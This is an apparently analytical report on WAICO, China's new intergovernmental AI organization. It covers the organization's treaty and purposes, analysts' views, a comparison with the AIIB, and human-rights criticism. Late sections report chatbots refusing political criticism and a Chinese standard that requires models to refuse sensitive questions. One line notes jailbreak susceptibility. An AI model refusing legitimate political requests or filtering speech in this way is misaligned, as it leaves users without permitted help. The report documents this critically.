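Xinhua, China's state news agency, called WAICO the "first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization" in a headline on 17 July. The article below it made a broader claim, calling WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization to deal with the opportunities and challenges of "thinking machines", which would also rule out an earlier regional organization.

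**Intergovernmental** fits WAICO, whose members are states, but it also fits GPAI, which governments launched in June 2020.

**AI** has to mean that the organization works mainly on AI. Otherwise the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the OECD would all count as earlier AI organizations, since they worked on AI for years before 2026. The same condition excludes the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020 and based in Riyadh, which covers the whole digital economy.

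**Global** could mean that every state may join, that members come from several continents, or that most of the world belongs. WAICO seems to be open to every state, and its members certainly come from several continents, though none is known to be from Oceania. Its membership is far from covering most of the world. GPAI has members on every inhabited continent, but its values test makes it less open than WAICO.

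The comparison depends on the word "organization", which in international law normally means a body that states create by treaty, or by a similar legal instrument, and that has a legal personality separate from its members'. GPAI has a council and written rules, which the council revised in Tokyo in November 2022, according to GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). But it has no founding treaty, and the OECD hosts it. The UN's Dialogue and Panel are parts of the UN. The AI safety institutes form a network of government offices.

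The Armenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's convention the first legally binding international treaty to protect human rights in the use of AI. This does not contradict the Chinese claim, because the convention sets rules for states and provides for regular meetings of its parties but does not create a separate organization.

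The word **first** in Xinhua's claim, which it made the day after the signing, is premature because no state had ratified the agreement by then. Until the treaty enters into force, WAICO has no legal personality of its own, which is the same reason GPAI does not qualify.

Once it does, the claim will be correct in the legal sense, because WAICO will be the first treaty-based organization of states devoted mainly to AI and open to members worldwide. In the everyday sense of "organization", GPAI preceded it by six years.

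## What Western analysts say the organization is for

Analysts differ on the purpose of WAICO, the first treaty organization for AI. They have given five main answers: it will make rules that rival those of Western-led bodies, spread Chinese technology, gather developing countries' support for use at the UN, exist mostly for show, or do useful work that Western governments should join. Many analysts hold two or three of these views, and a few work in Israel, Pakistan or China.

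Most of these analysts did not discuss the treaty's articles. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, describes the main ones. WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council of all members. The Council decides by consensus, or by two thirds of the members present and voting if every effort at consensus has failed. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China and Russia have both decided to join, so one more state could be enough to bring it into force. The voting rule and the ratification threshold are therefore public, although the official summaries leave them out.

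The voting rule gives China no veto, which bears on every claim that China will control the organization. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. It could have more control in the early months, when there may be few members. If there were only three, China and one friendly government could outvote the third and adopt the first budget and rules of procedure.

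### A rival center for making rules

Guey and colleagues explain WAICO using the political science concept of "competitive regime creation". Julia Morse and Robert Keohane used the term in 2014 for cases where states that dislike an existing institution's rules set up a new institution to challenge them. Such states could instead seek reform from inside or take the issue to another existing body. The term applies only if the new institution's rules conflict with the old ones or change them significantly.

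A competing organization does not always divide states into camps. Germany and other states founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power. Most of the older agency's members later joined the new one as well.

Applied to WAICO, the argument looks like this:

1. China and many developing countries are dissatisfied with AI bodies that they did not design and often cannot join.
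2. WAICO will produce governance rules and technical standards.
3. These will differ enough from Western ones that governments and companies have to choose.
4. WAICO will therefore be a rival center for making rules.

Decent evidence supports the first two steps. Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, says developing countries are wary of taking rules from institutions they didn't build, and calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership on AI. According to Magliveras, the treaty also tasks WAICO with aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This settles a point on which the Chinese and Russian summaries differed.

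The argument depends on the third step, which has no evidence yet because WAICO has not written any rules. It may never write binding ones. Magliveras thinks the organization could adopt legally binding principles without a further treaty, but the way Russia accepted the agreement suggests that Russian lawyers found no such power in the text.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to believe. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO doesn't need to replace any existing body. Caster says it can convene governments, train officials and coordinate research until Chinese approaches seem normal, and its members can then promote those approaches in more influential forums. This version doesn't depend on a conflict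 of rules, but it is also harder to disprove, because almost any training course would fit it.

Chinese officials reply that the UN remains the "main channel" and that WAICO supports it. But an analysis by a Chinese research institute, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, describes "two divergent paths" for AI governance, one led by China through WAICO and the other by the United States, according to a summary by China Policy. The institute also lists common rules for classifying the risks of large models, and standards for algorithm transparency, among WAICO's core functions. Caixin Global, a Chinese business outlet, also refers to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. These two sources support the rivalry claim better than much of the Western criticism does, though neither speaks for the government.

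WAICO's first technical standard will be good evidence for or against the rivalry claim. The claim will look wrong if WAICO adopts standards from the International Organization for Standardization, where China and Western countries already work together. It will look much stronger if WAICO writes its own test for medical AI, for example, and members' regulators stop accepting European or American tests.

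### A channel for Chinese technology

In *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Vaknin (2026) argues that WAICO is a means of spreading Chinese technology and, with it, Chinese influence. He expects many countries to adopt Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for most purposes. As local engineers learn these models and build applications on them, switching becomes expensive. In his view, WAICO's training and partnerships would speed up this process and give China lasting influence even if its models were never the best.

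Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without models like Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released just before the July conference. According to the paper, Kimi K3 ranked third in August on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two Anthropic models.

Vaknin's conclusion depends on WAICO speeding up adoption, which is the hardest part of the argument to show. Chinese models spread quickly before the organization existed, and Indian startups use them although India did not join. WAICO would have to increase adoption beyond what this already strong trend would produce.

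It might do so with the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. A user would need at least 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chips just to hold the model, and few ministries in Africa own that many. The rest would have to rent access from a cloud company. The treaty gives WAICO a platform for matching members' supply with members' demand, and a Chinese cloud company would be an obvious match. But Kimi K3's weights are open, so a company from another country could also run the model and sell access to it.

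Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, doubts that the strategy will make much money. She argues in CEIAS's collection that nobody can charge a high price for long when anyone can download the weights. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, writing with colleagues, reports finding in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and rely increasingly on foreign customers. Together, these accounts suggest that the companies badly need foreign sales but may earn thin margins on them. The Chinese government could still think a subsidized channel worthwhile for the influence it brings.

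Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expects norms and standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. A hospital that adopts a Chinese system, for example, would also adopt its maker's choices about logging, testing and blocked content, whatever the WAICO Council had decided.

The Chinese reply, made by the Zhongjiao institute, is that these models come without geopolitical conditions, whereas the United States restricts its best ones. This describes recent practice fairly well, but it may not remain true. Chatham House notes that Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that they may not have heard about the plans, that officials may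 disagree, or that the restriction may be narrower than reported. A broad restriction would undermine both the Chinese reply and Vaknin's argument, because WAICO would have fewer models to spread.

Not all members see themselves as customers. Russia joined partly to sell its own technology, and no known rule reserves the matching platform for Chinese suppliers. The platform's contracts will therefore be useful evidence of whether WAICO spreads Chinese technology, as will a comparison of similar countries such as Togo, which signed, and neighboring Benin, which did not. If Chinese technology spreads just as fast in Benin, WAICO is probably not the cause.

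### A caucus for use at the United Nations

Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment two months before the signing, that China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. Guey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, calling WAICO "a caucus with an address" (a caucus is a group that agrees on a position before a larger meeting). Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

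Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and developing countries hold a majority. China cannot write the UN's texts on AI by itself, but a draft that 38 governments had already agreed on would have sponsors and momentum from the start. If WAICO's meetings produced such drafts, China would gain influence at the UN without WAICO making any rules of its own.

Magliveras writes that one of WAICO's functions under the treaty is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". The phrase could mean that WAICO follows what the UN decides, or that its members bring the UN an agreed position. Either way, Magliveras doubts that the UN could ignore an organization that had produced serious rules on AI. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

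China and Zambia already lead a bigger group at the UN. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building consists of eighty countries and UN entities, Basu reports. WAICO has fewer than half as many members, but it would add a permanent staff who could write drafts and track them between meetings, which matters to foreign ministries with only one or two people working on AI.

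The claim therefore depends on whether members will take positions in WAICO that they would not have taken anyway. Basu doubts they will. He argues that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace did not win full agreement from developing countries, many of which want both state control and protection for rights. He also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. That remark is now out of date, since 37 other states signed within six months, but signing required so little of them that his doubt about their values still stands.

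Chinese scholars hardly dispute that WAICO is meant to strengthen developing countries' collective position. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, says it strengthens their "representation and voice". Much of the disagreement is about whose views WAICO will represent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the July conference that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua reported this alongside his description of WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. Developing countries can share Guterres's complaint without agreeing with China on how to govern AI.

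Agreeing on a position in advance is also normal at the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU presented a single statement at the Geneva dialogue in July. The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be the first good chance to see whether WAICO's members do the same. A joint statement would support the claim that WAICO is a caucus, especially if some signatories had taken a different position in 2026. The claim would be hard to defend if Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia kept speaking for themselves and disagreed with China about safety or rights.

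### Mostly for show

Blablová also summarizes the case that WAICO is mainly symbolic, calling it an "institutionalized container" for AI activities that China was already carrying out with individual countries. The programs that Xi announced in July are China's own, so on this view they would happen without WAICO, which adds only a name and a building.

Others share parts of this view. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations have not been particularly successful, and that she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries signs. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Jamestown Foundation), Thome (2026) notes that little is known about WAICO and suggests watching whether it expands. It has expanded since July, but no OECD member is known to have joined, so Schaefer's condition is only partly met.

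In early December this was still the easiest of the five claims to defend, because WAICO had not visibly done anything. But the claim is also about the future, and the treaty gives some reason to doubt it, because it contains rules that governments would not have needed if they wanted only a ceremony. According to Magliveras, members must pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, with possible adjustments for a country's development and ability to pay. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid contributions.

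The scale also suggests who will pay for the programs. In the postal union, the top class pays 50 units and the least developed countries can pay half a unit. If WAICO copied those classes and put China at the top, a least developed member such as Ethiopia could pay as little as a hundredth of China's share. Dues that low could support an office but probably not much computing power. The rest would have to come from donations. The treaty allows these from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. If a Chinese AI company offered to fund WAICO's courses, for example, the Council would have to decide whether the company was using the gift as marketing.

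Bilal Habib Qazi of the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad takes a similar wait-and-see position. In Asia Times (2026), he calls the move from a vague proposal to a signed agreement "real progress", but says governments should see the training places and technology before giving Beijing credit. He also describes WAICO as fairly conventional great-power diplomacy. He does not speak for Pakistan, but his view shows that analysts in a member state don't necessarily accept China's description of the organization.

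The first budget should largely show what WAICO is for. If it pays for projects proposed by members other than China, WAICO will be more than a container for Chinese programs. Blablová will have been right if the organization is still relabeling Chinese courses at the end of 2027.

### An opening that Western governments should take

The best-known case for engagement is a 2025 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which argued in its title that China was leading the world on AI governance and that "other countries must engage". The editorial appeared before the treaty was signed, so it supported discussing a proposal with China more than joining the resulting organization. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* says the main reason to engage is to avoid fragmented safety standards and rising risks.

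Graylin has since argued in more detail that both views of WAICO are partly right, because China intends it as a competitor but its actual work complements the UN's. The UN also wants to provide training and access to computing, so he argues that a boycott would leave that work to China. He recommends observer status, technical work on standards for evaluating models, and links to an AI fund that Guterres has proposed, all of which would cost less than membership.

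The safety argument for engagement starts with the spread of Chinese models, whose weaknesses therefore affect users everywhere. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, people outside its member states would benefit too. Western experts could help design the tests, and would have more influence if they took part.

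All this assumes that outsiders can influence Chinese safety practice through WAICO. Graylin's findings in Shanghai make that doubtful. He reports that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that regulators cared most about controlling content. He expects little interest in proposals about losing control of AI, and more in joint work against criminals or terrorists who misuse it. Several people he met supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they spoke of linking it to the UN. His colleague Paul Triolo is more hopeful about Chinese safety research, and describes a growing network that includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. Western governments could work with those institutions without going through WAICO.

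Some of the enthusiasm is for a stronger organization than the actual WAICO. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, carried a proposal for a WAICO with authority to harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance, also on the model of the IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Magliveras's list of the actual WAICO's functions includes addressing risks together and sharing best practices, but not monitoring compliance.

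Joining also carries risks for American allies. Vaknin advises Israel to stay out and monitor WAICO's standards and partnerships, since membership could cause friction with Washington and complicate Israel's place in Western technology groups. Observer status would presumably cause less trouble, though the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" makes this uncertain. Qazi, by contrast, thinks the invitation to help write rules is worth engaging with for countries that have long had to accept rules written by others.

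Graylin suggested watching for WAICO's first work program and for an OECD member seeking observer status. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The case for engagement would fail if the Council refused Western observers or kept them out of important meetings. It would be much stronger if observers got even one useful safety test adopted.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Western governments have faced a similar choice before. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to lend for roads, power stations and other projects. According to China-US Focus, sceptics in Washington called it a geopolitical tool that would undermine the World Bank, weaken environmental safeguards and spread Beijing's influence. Britain applied to join in March 2015 despite American objections, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days.

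| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 57 | 38 by China's count |
| OECD members among the founders | 21 | None of the 37 named |
| India | Founding member | Did not sign |
| United States and Japan | Declined to join | Did not sign |
| Votes | Mostly by capital; China has a little over a quarter | One per member |
| What China can block alone | Decisions needing three quarters of the votes | Nothing, once the Council votes |
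| Resources | $66 billion in assets | No budget announced |

On paper, China has less control over WAICO than over the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which many Western states joined. China's share of the AIIB's votes lets it block the largest decisions, including the choice of president. Srinivas and Bedford (2025), in *China-Based Multilateral Development Banks and Their Role in Global Development Finance*, write that China has no unilateral veto at the bank, but this is true only of ordinary decisions. Voting rules therefore cannot explain why Western governments accepted the AIIB and avoided WAICO.

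The bank's record better supports those who expected it to fit in with existing institutions. Huang (2015), in *Demystifying the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, predicted that it would complement the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, not compete with them. The Oman Observer reports that half of its financing is now in partnership with other multilateral institutions. Fortune (2025) reports that it remains much smaller than the World Bank, which has $411 billion in assets. Srinivas and Bedford conclude from its accounts and governance that it is a credible multilateral institution and not just a Chinese tool.

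But the bank can work with older institutions and still compete with them. Huikuri and Shim (2026) examined all 354 of its projects and found that it was more likely to fund countries that had already borrowed from the World Bank, and to send experienced staff there. They interpret this as a strategy of targeting the World Bank's existing clients, and found no evidence that borrower demand explained it. WAICO could do the same, running joint courses with UN agencies while competing with them for the loyalty of the governments that attend.

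Fair Observer's *China’s Grip Tightens on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2026) is more critical. It argues that the appointment of Zou Jiayi as president in January 2026 shows the bank's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and that other members provide cover for China's aims. The appointment alone is weak evidence, since every permanent president of the World Bank has been an American. Canada froze its dealings with the bank in 2023 over a more specific concern, after a Canadian executive there resigned and alleged that party members dominated the bank, which the bank denied.

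Vaknin says the two organizations are treated differently because great-power rivalry was milder in 2015 and infrastructure loans mattered less to security than AI does now. He is probably right, but China's own needs have changed too. The AIIB borrows on financial markets, and its rich shareholders helped it win the top credit rating in 2017. An organization that trains officials and matches suppliers with customers doesn't need a credit rating, so China can manage without Western members.

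Western states also had more to gain from the bank. Their companies could compete for its contracts, and their governments joined while the founding articles were still under negotiation. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2015 that China had offered to give up a veto over the bank's day-to-day decisions to win European founders. WAICO's agreement is already signed, so a Western government that applied now would have to accept the text as written. The rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the choice of the first head are still undecided, but only states that have ratified will be able to vote on them.

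## The human-rights criticism

Rights organizations have said little about WAICO itself. By early December, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now and Freedom House did not appear to have published statements on it, and no UN human rights expert seems to have commented. The main criticism came from ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and from Human Rights in China (HRIC), which Chinese students and scientists living abroad founded in 1989.

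Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 wrote in the CEIAS collection on 4 August that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet and AI within its borders. In practice, he argued, this means deferring to governments that control information. He called Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe, but conceded that China's bid for leadership was so far "more aspirational than impactful". In its July report, HRIC (2026) asked whether China's growing role could make political censorship a normal part of AI safety.

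Two days after the signing, András Hárs, who teaches international law in Budapest, wrote in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that none of the statements on the organization had discussed human rights. Hárs added that it would take "logical acrobatics" to find them in the phrase "safe use of AI".

Other criticism from that month was about China more generally, not WAICO. On 2 July, the Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) warned against ignoring censorship and repression for the sake of US-China cooperation on AI. In Campaign for Uyghurs' *50+ Uyghur Groups Call for the Repeal of the Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), more than 50 Uyghur groups condemned a new Chinese law on ethnic unity as forced assimilation.

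### RightsCon and Guterres

The larger organizations did speak out about a dispute in Zambia, which signed the agreement eleven weeks later. RightsCon, the largest conference on technology and human rights, was due to open in Lusaka on 5 May. In late April the Zambian government postponed it, first citing security clearances for some speakers and then a need for "comprehensive disclosure" about the topics. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia Summit on Human Rights Technology Effectively Canceled* (2026) called these reasons "flimsy".

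Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives the organizers' own explanation. Amnesty International's *Zambia* (2026) reports that Zambian officials had told the organizers that Chinese diplomats were applying pressure over Taiwanese groups' participation. Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon canceled after Zambia requires full alignment with national values* cites a Zambian news site's report that the Chinese government had donated the venue. The evidence of Chinese pressure is second-hand, but ARTICLE 19 considered many of the claims about foreign pressure "well-founded". WAICO had no part in the dispute, but the dispute suggests that critics of China could find it hard to get a hearing at an organization based in Shanghai.

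No prominent organization appears to have criticized UN Secretary-General António Guterres for attending the signing, although he said less about rights in Shanghai than he had in Geneva. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that on 6 July he named human rights as one of four priorities for AI governance, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Eleven days later, in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he named only capacity, safety and sustainability, and gave human rights one short sentence under safety.

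Hárs thought Guterres had avoided explicitly endorsing WAICO. That seems generous, because Guterres praised China's 2023 Initiative in his speech as a sign of "commitment and leadership" and called WAICO its natural development. According to *Xi voices firm support for UN in meeting with Guterres* (2026), from China's National People's Congress, he said in the meeting that same day that China had set an example for the world in supporting multilateralism, though the UN might have worded this differently.

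### The members' records

One objection is that the members' conduct disqualifies them from governing AI. Many of them have poor human-rights records. The UN human rights office found in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights and civil liberties, rated more than half of the 37 named signatories "not free" in its 2025 report. It rated Brazil, Dominica, Senegal and South Africa as free.

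It is less clear what these records should disqualify the members from. At least nine of the signatories had seats on the UN's 47-member Human Rights Council in 2026. All the signatories belong to the International Telecommunication Union, which writes technical standards for communications networks. If bad records barred governments from working together on AI, most organizations open to every country would have to stop working on it too.

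The objection is more convincing as a concern about who will be heard. The Human Rights Foundation says China has systematically silenced the journalists, lawyers and labor advocates who challenge harm from AI. SESEC describes observer status at WAICO as open to states and intergovernmental organizations, so a group like ARTICLE 19 has no known way to take part. Caster similarly complains that China prefers forums where only governments negotiate to those that include companies, engineers and campaigners.

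The Council could still let outsiders into its working groups, and its rules of procedure are not yet written. But rights groups would need an invitation from governments they often criticize.

### What the agreement says about rights

The objection that the agreement lacks safeguards is the best supported, though not fully proved. According to Magliveras, the purposes in Article 2 include a "human-centric approach", ethical and trustworthy AI, and a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development. In context, "non-discriminatory" probably refers to the treatment of countries and their companies, for example under export controls. It is less likely to cover a face-recognition system that misidentifies people with dark skin.

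SESEC adds that the organization respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", an idea that Chinese diplomats often use to argue that each country should pursue human rights in its own way. Neither account mentions a human rights clause, but they don't describe the whole treaty, so the preamble or an article they omit could contain one.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, according to Magliveras. This excludes weapons, but police cameras would normally count as civilian.

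China used stronger language in its 2023 Initiative, which listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. The Initiative also called for protecting personal privacy and avoiding discrimination based on ethnicity, belief or gender. If the treaty leaves all this out, its drafters did not use suitable wording that was already available.

### Whether the UN Charter fills the gap

A defender of the agreement could point out that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include "promoting and encouraging respect for human rights" (Article 1(3)). It is unclear whether this reference creates a duty.

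It adds no new duty for members, because they accepted these purposes when they joined the UN. They also pledged, in Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, to work with the UN to promote respect for human rights.

The Charter's purposes have some legal force. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's apartheid policy in Namibia was a flagrant violation of the Charter's purposes and principles. A WAICO member could therefore argue that a joint project to identify people by ethnicity was outside the organization's lawful powers. But the Council would presumably decide that itself, and no known clause lets an outside court rule on it. The reference to the Charter is at most a weak limit on WAICO, and a person harmed by a government could not use it to make a claim.

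Of the 37 named signatories, 31 are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression. A clear rights clause would make the most difference to the other six: Brunei, China, Cuba, Malaysia, Myanmar and Oman. A privacy clause would mostly repeat existing commitments for Brazil or Kenya, but it would be a significant new commitment for China, which signed the covenant in 1998 and never ratified it.

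### "People-centred" and the Council of Europe's convention

Lingua Sinica (2026), which follows Chinese media, traces "people-centered" to Xi's 2023 Initiative. The term describes whom AI should benefit. A right goes further because it lets a person object to something the government considers beneficial. A city that installed cameras to reduce theft could honestly call them people-centered even though they recorded everyone who walked past.

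The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is written in terms of what governments must do for people.

| Subject | Council of Europe convention | Shanghai agreement, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Parties must keep AI activities consistent with their rights obligations (Article 4) | WAICO follows the UN Charter's purposes |
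| Privacy | Parties must protect privacy and personal data (Article 11) | Not mentioned |
| Remedies | People must be able to contest decisions and complain to an authority (Article 14) | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance and censorship | The preamble opposes arbitrary or unlawful use for repression | Not mentioned |
| Bans | Parties must assess whether some uses need one (Article 16) | Not mentioned |
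| Outside voices | Parties must seek public consultation on important questions (Article 19) | Not mentioned |
| Reporting | Parties report within two years, then periodically (Article 24) | Not mentioned |
| Exemptions | National defense; parties need not apply it to national security | Military AI is outside WAICO's work |

Georgia has signed both the convention and the Shanghai agreement. If the convention bound Georgia and police in Tbilisi identified a protester from street cameras, the government would have to protect her personal data, make sure she had enough information to contest any decision based on the system, and let her complain to a Georgian authority. Judging by the public accounts, the Shanghai agreement would give her nothing new.

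The convention has a large gap too. If Georgia said the cameras protected national security, the convention would not require it to apply the rules to them. Georgia would still have to respect international human rights law, but a protester would most need the convention's protection in such a case. The convention also lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. According to Magliveras, no state had ratified it by August 2026, so it was not directly protecting anyone either.

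### Surveillance exports

The objection about technology begins with solid evidence that China exports a great deal of surveillance equipment. In March, the interviewee in Global Issues' *China* (2026) said Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE had installed surveillance and "safe city" systems (networks of cameras and control rooms for the police) in more than 100 countries. The interview gives no method for the count. It names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the biggest recipients, neither of which has signed the Shanghai agreement.

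*The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how Chinese authorities use AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent early. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the report's description of China as the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

An older study by economists at Harvard and MIT has firmer numbers. They counted 201 Chinese export deals for face recognition and 128 by American companies, Wired reported in January 2023. They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the technology from China, particularly in years of political unrest. The count doesn't show how well the systems work or how the police use them, and the data are now several years old.

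The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Zambia get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. Huawei denied it.

Training is another channel. Freedom House found in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese courses or seminars on new media or information management. Vietnam and Tanzania, both now WAICO signatories, passed restrictive internet laws after such contacts with China. That does not prove the contacts caused the laws, since both governments had their own reasons to want them.

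No known surveillance export has involved WAICO. The organization had had little opportunity to take part in one, since on 9 November, as 曹 and 孙 reported, the foreign ministry was still talking about getting it to operate. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 3* (Vachon), from the Human Rights Foundation, examines surveillance exports to members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Nearly all of those members later signed the Shanghai agreement, but the exports went ahead without WAICO.

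The objection is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one. If an interior ministry used WAICO's matching platform to request a camera system, several Chinese companies could offer one, and no known rule would require anyone to check how the police planned to use it. The objection would be much stronger if the platform began listing police systems, or if WAICO's courses covered managing public opinion.

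### Political filtering in Chinese models

HRIC tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a handful of questions. It asked the model to assess Xi Jinping and, separately, the Communist Party, and asked about the events of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. HRIC reports that Kimi gave the same reply to all three, beginning "Hello, dear user, let's switch to another topic". Kimi answered directly and in detail when asked how to evaluate Donald Trump.

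This is a demonstration more than a study, and it does not show where the filtering happens. The identical reply to three different questions seems to come from a separate filter in Moonshot's own service. A ministry in Lusaka that downloaded the model would not get that filter, though it would still get any bias the model had learned in training. Users can reduce some of that bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions on topics censored in China.

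Larger tests also find political bias. The US government's AI testing center reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. ASPI's researchers gave several models politically sensitive images and measured how much their answers differed in meaning.

American models have a related problem. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models from China and elsewhere. According to HRIC, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, and 14% of those involving more permissive countries. Some models would criticize American or British leaders but not China's. An American chatbot might therefore also refuse to help someone in Belarus write a satire of the president.

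WAICO could have more influence through standards than through any particular model. HRIC cites a July report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the party's narratives as a security risk. Under China's basic standard for these services, a company must keep a bank of test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The standard covers risks such as fraud and discrimination, but also content that undermines state power or "core socialist values".

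WAICO is meant to align its members' technical standards. If it adopted the Chinese standard in full, a Kenyan company might have to filter political speech to pass a safety test. WAICO could instead adopt only the testing method and let each country write its own questions. That would be easier for Brazil to accept, but it would also give every member government a ready-made tool for censorship. WAICO has not proposed either approach.

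### China's reply on development

China's main answer is that development is itself a human right. Its submission to the UN calls development a fundamental right in the digital era and says a few developed countries should not dictate the rules for AI, according to the Chinese institute's paper, as summarized by China Policy. On this view, a treaty that brings medical AI to a rural clinic protects rights even if its text doesn't mention them.

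The right to development is well established in UN texts. The General Assembly declared it in 1986, with only the United States voting against. But under Article 6 of that declaration, all human rights are indivisible, and states should remove obstacles to development that result from failing to observe civil and political rights. Governments, including China's, also agreed at a 1993 world conference in Vienna that a lack of development does not justify restricting other rights. The clinic is a good reason to support WAICO's training, but not a reason to dismiss objections about cameras or censorship.

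China can also point to the International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, which the Shanghai Municipal Government lists among the key outcomes of the July conference. The city's account does not describe the plan's contents. Because the plan came from the conference and is not part of the treaty, it does not bind WAICO's members. The Council could adopt it as a policy for the matching platform, which would be an easy way to answer some of the criticism.

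### Western surveillance tools

Another reply, which is true, is that Western companies sell surveillance tools too. Serbia has bought from both Chinese and Western suppliers. Belgrade installed Huawei cameras capable of face recognition, and Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had used equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of journalists and activists before infecting them with spyware. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had helped build China's own surveillance system over many years. HRIC notes that Apple won approval to launch its AI features in China using Alibaba's Qwen model and Baidu's search engine, which follows the government's censorship rules.

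These cases show that refusing Chinese technology would not by itself protect Serbian journalists, but they do not show that Chinese exports are harmless. Some Western governments also have rules that could block a sale. Since 2021, EU law has required a license for certain exports of surveillance technology when there is a risk that the buyer will use it for repression. Enforcement has been uneven, but WAICO is not known to have any equivalent rule.

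### Working from inside

The last reply is that governments that care about rights can do more as members than as critics. Brazil or South Africa could propose excluding police surveillance systems from the platform, or requiring suppliers to assess the effect on human rights before a sale. They could also oppose a standard that required political filtering.

If all 38 founding members joined and voted, the four that Freedom House rated free would need nine more votes under the voting rules to block a bad standard. Those votes might come from countries with mixed records, such as Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia. The four would have little hope of passing a strong rights rule against China's wishes.

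Caster's worry about Serbia applies here too, because a democracy that joins gives the organization legitimacy whether or not it wins any votes. The timing also disadvantages the reformers. Only members that have ratified can vote, and the Council may already have decided what the platform can sell by the time Brazil's Congress approves the treaty.

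## How the organization relates to the United Nations and other AI agreements

WAICO is legally separate from the United Nations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent organization, and it appears to have no relationship agreement with the UN. Its promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter does not create one. A government that lost a vote on human rights in WAICO's Council could therefore still raise the matter at the UN.

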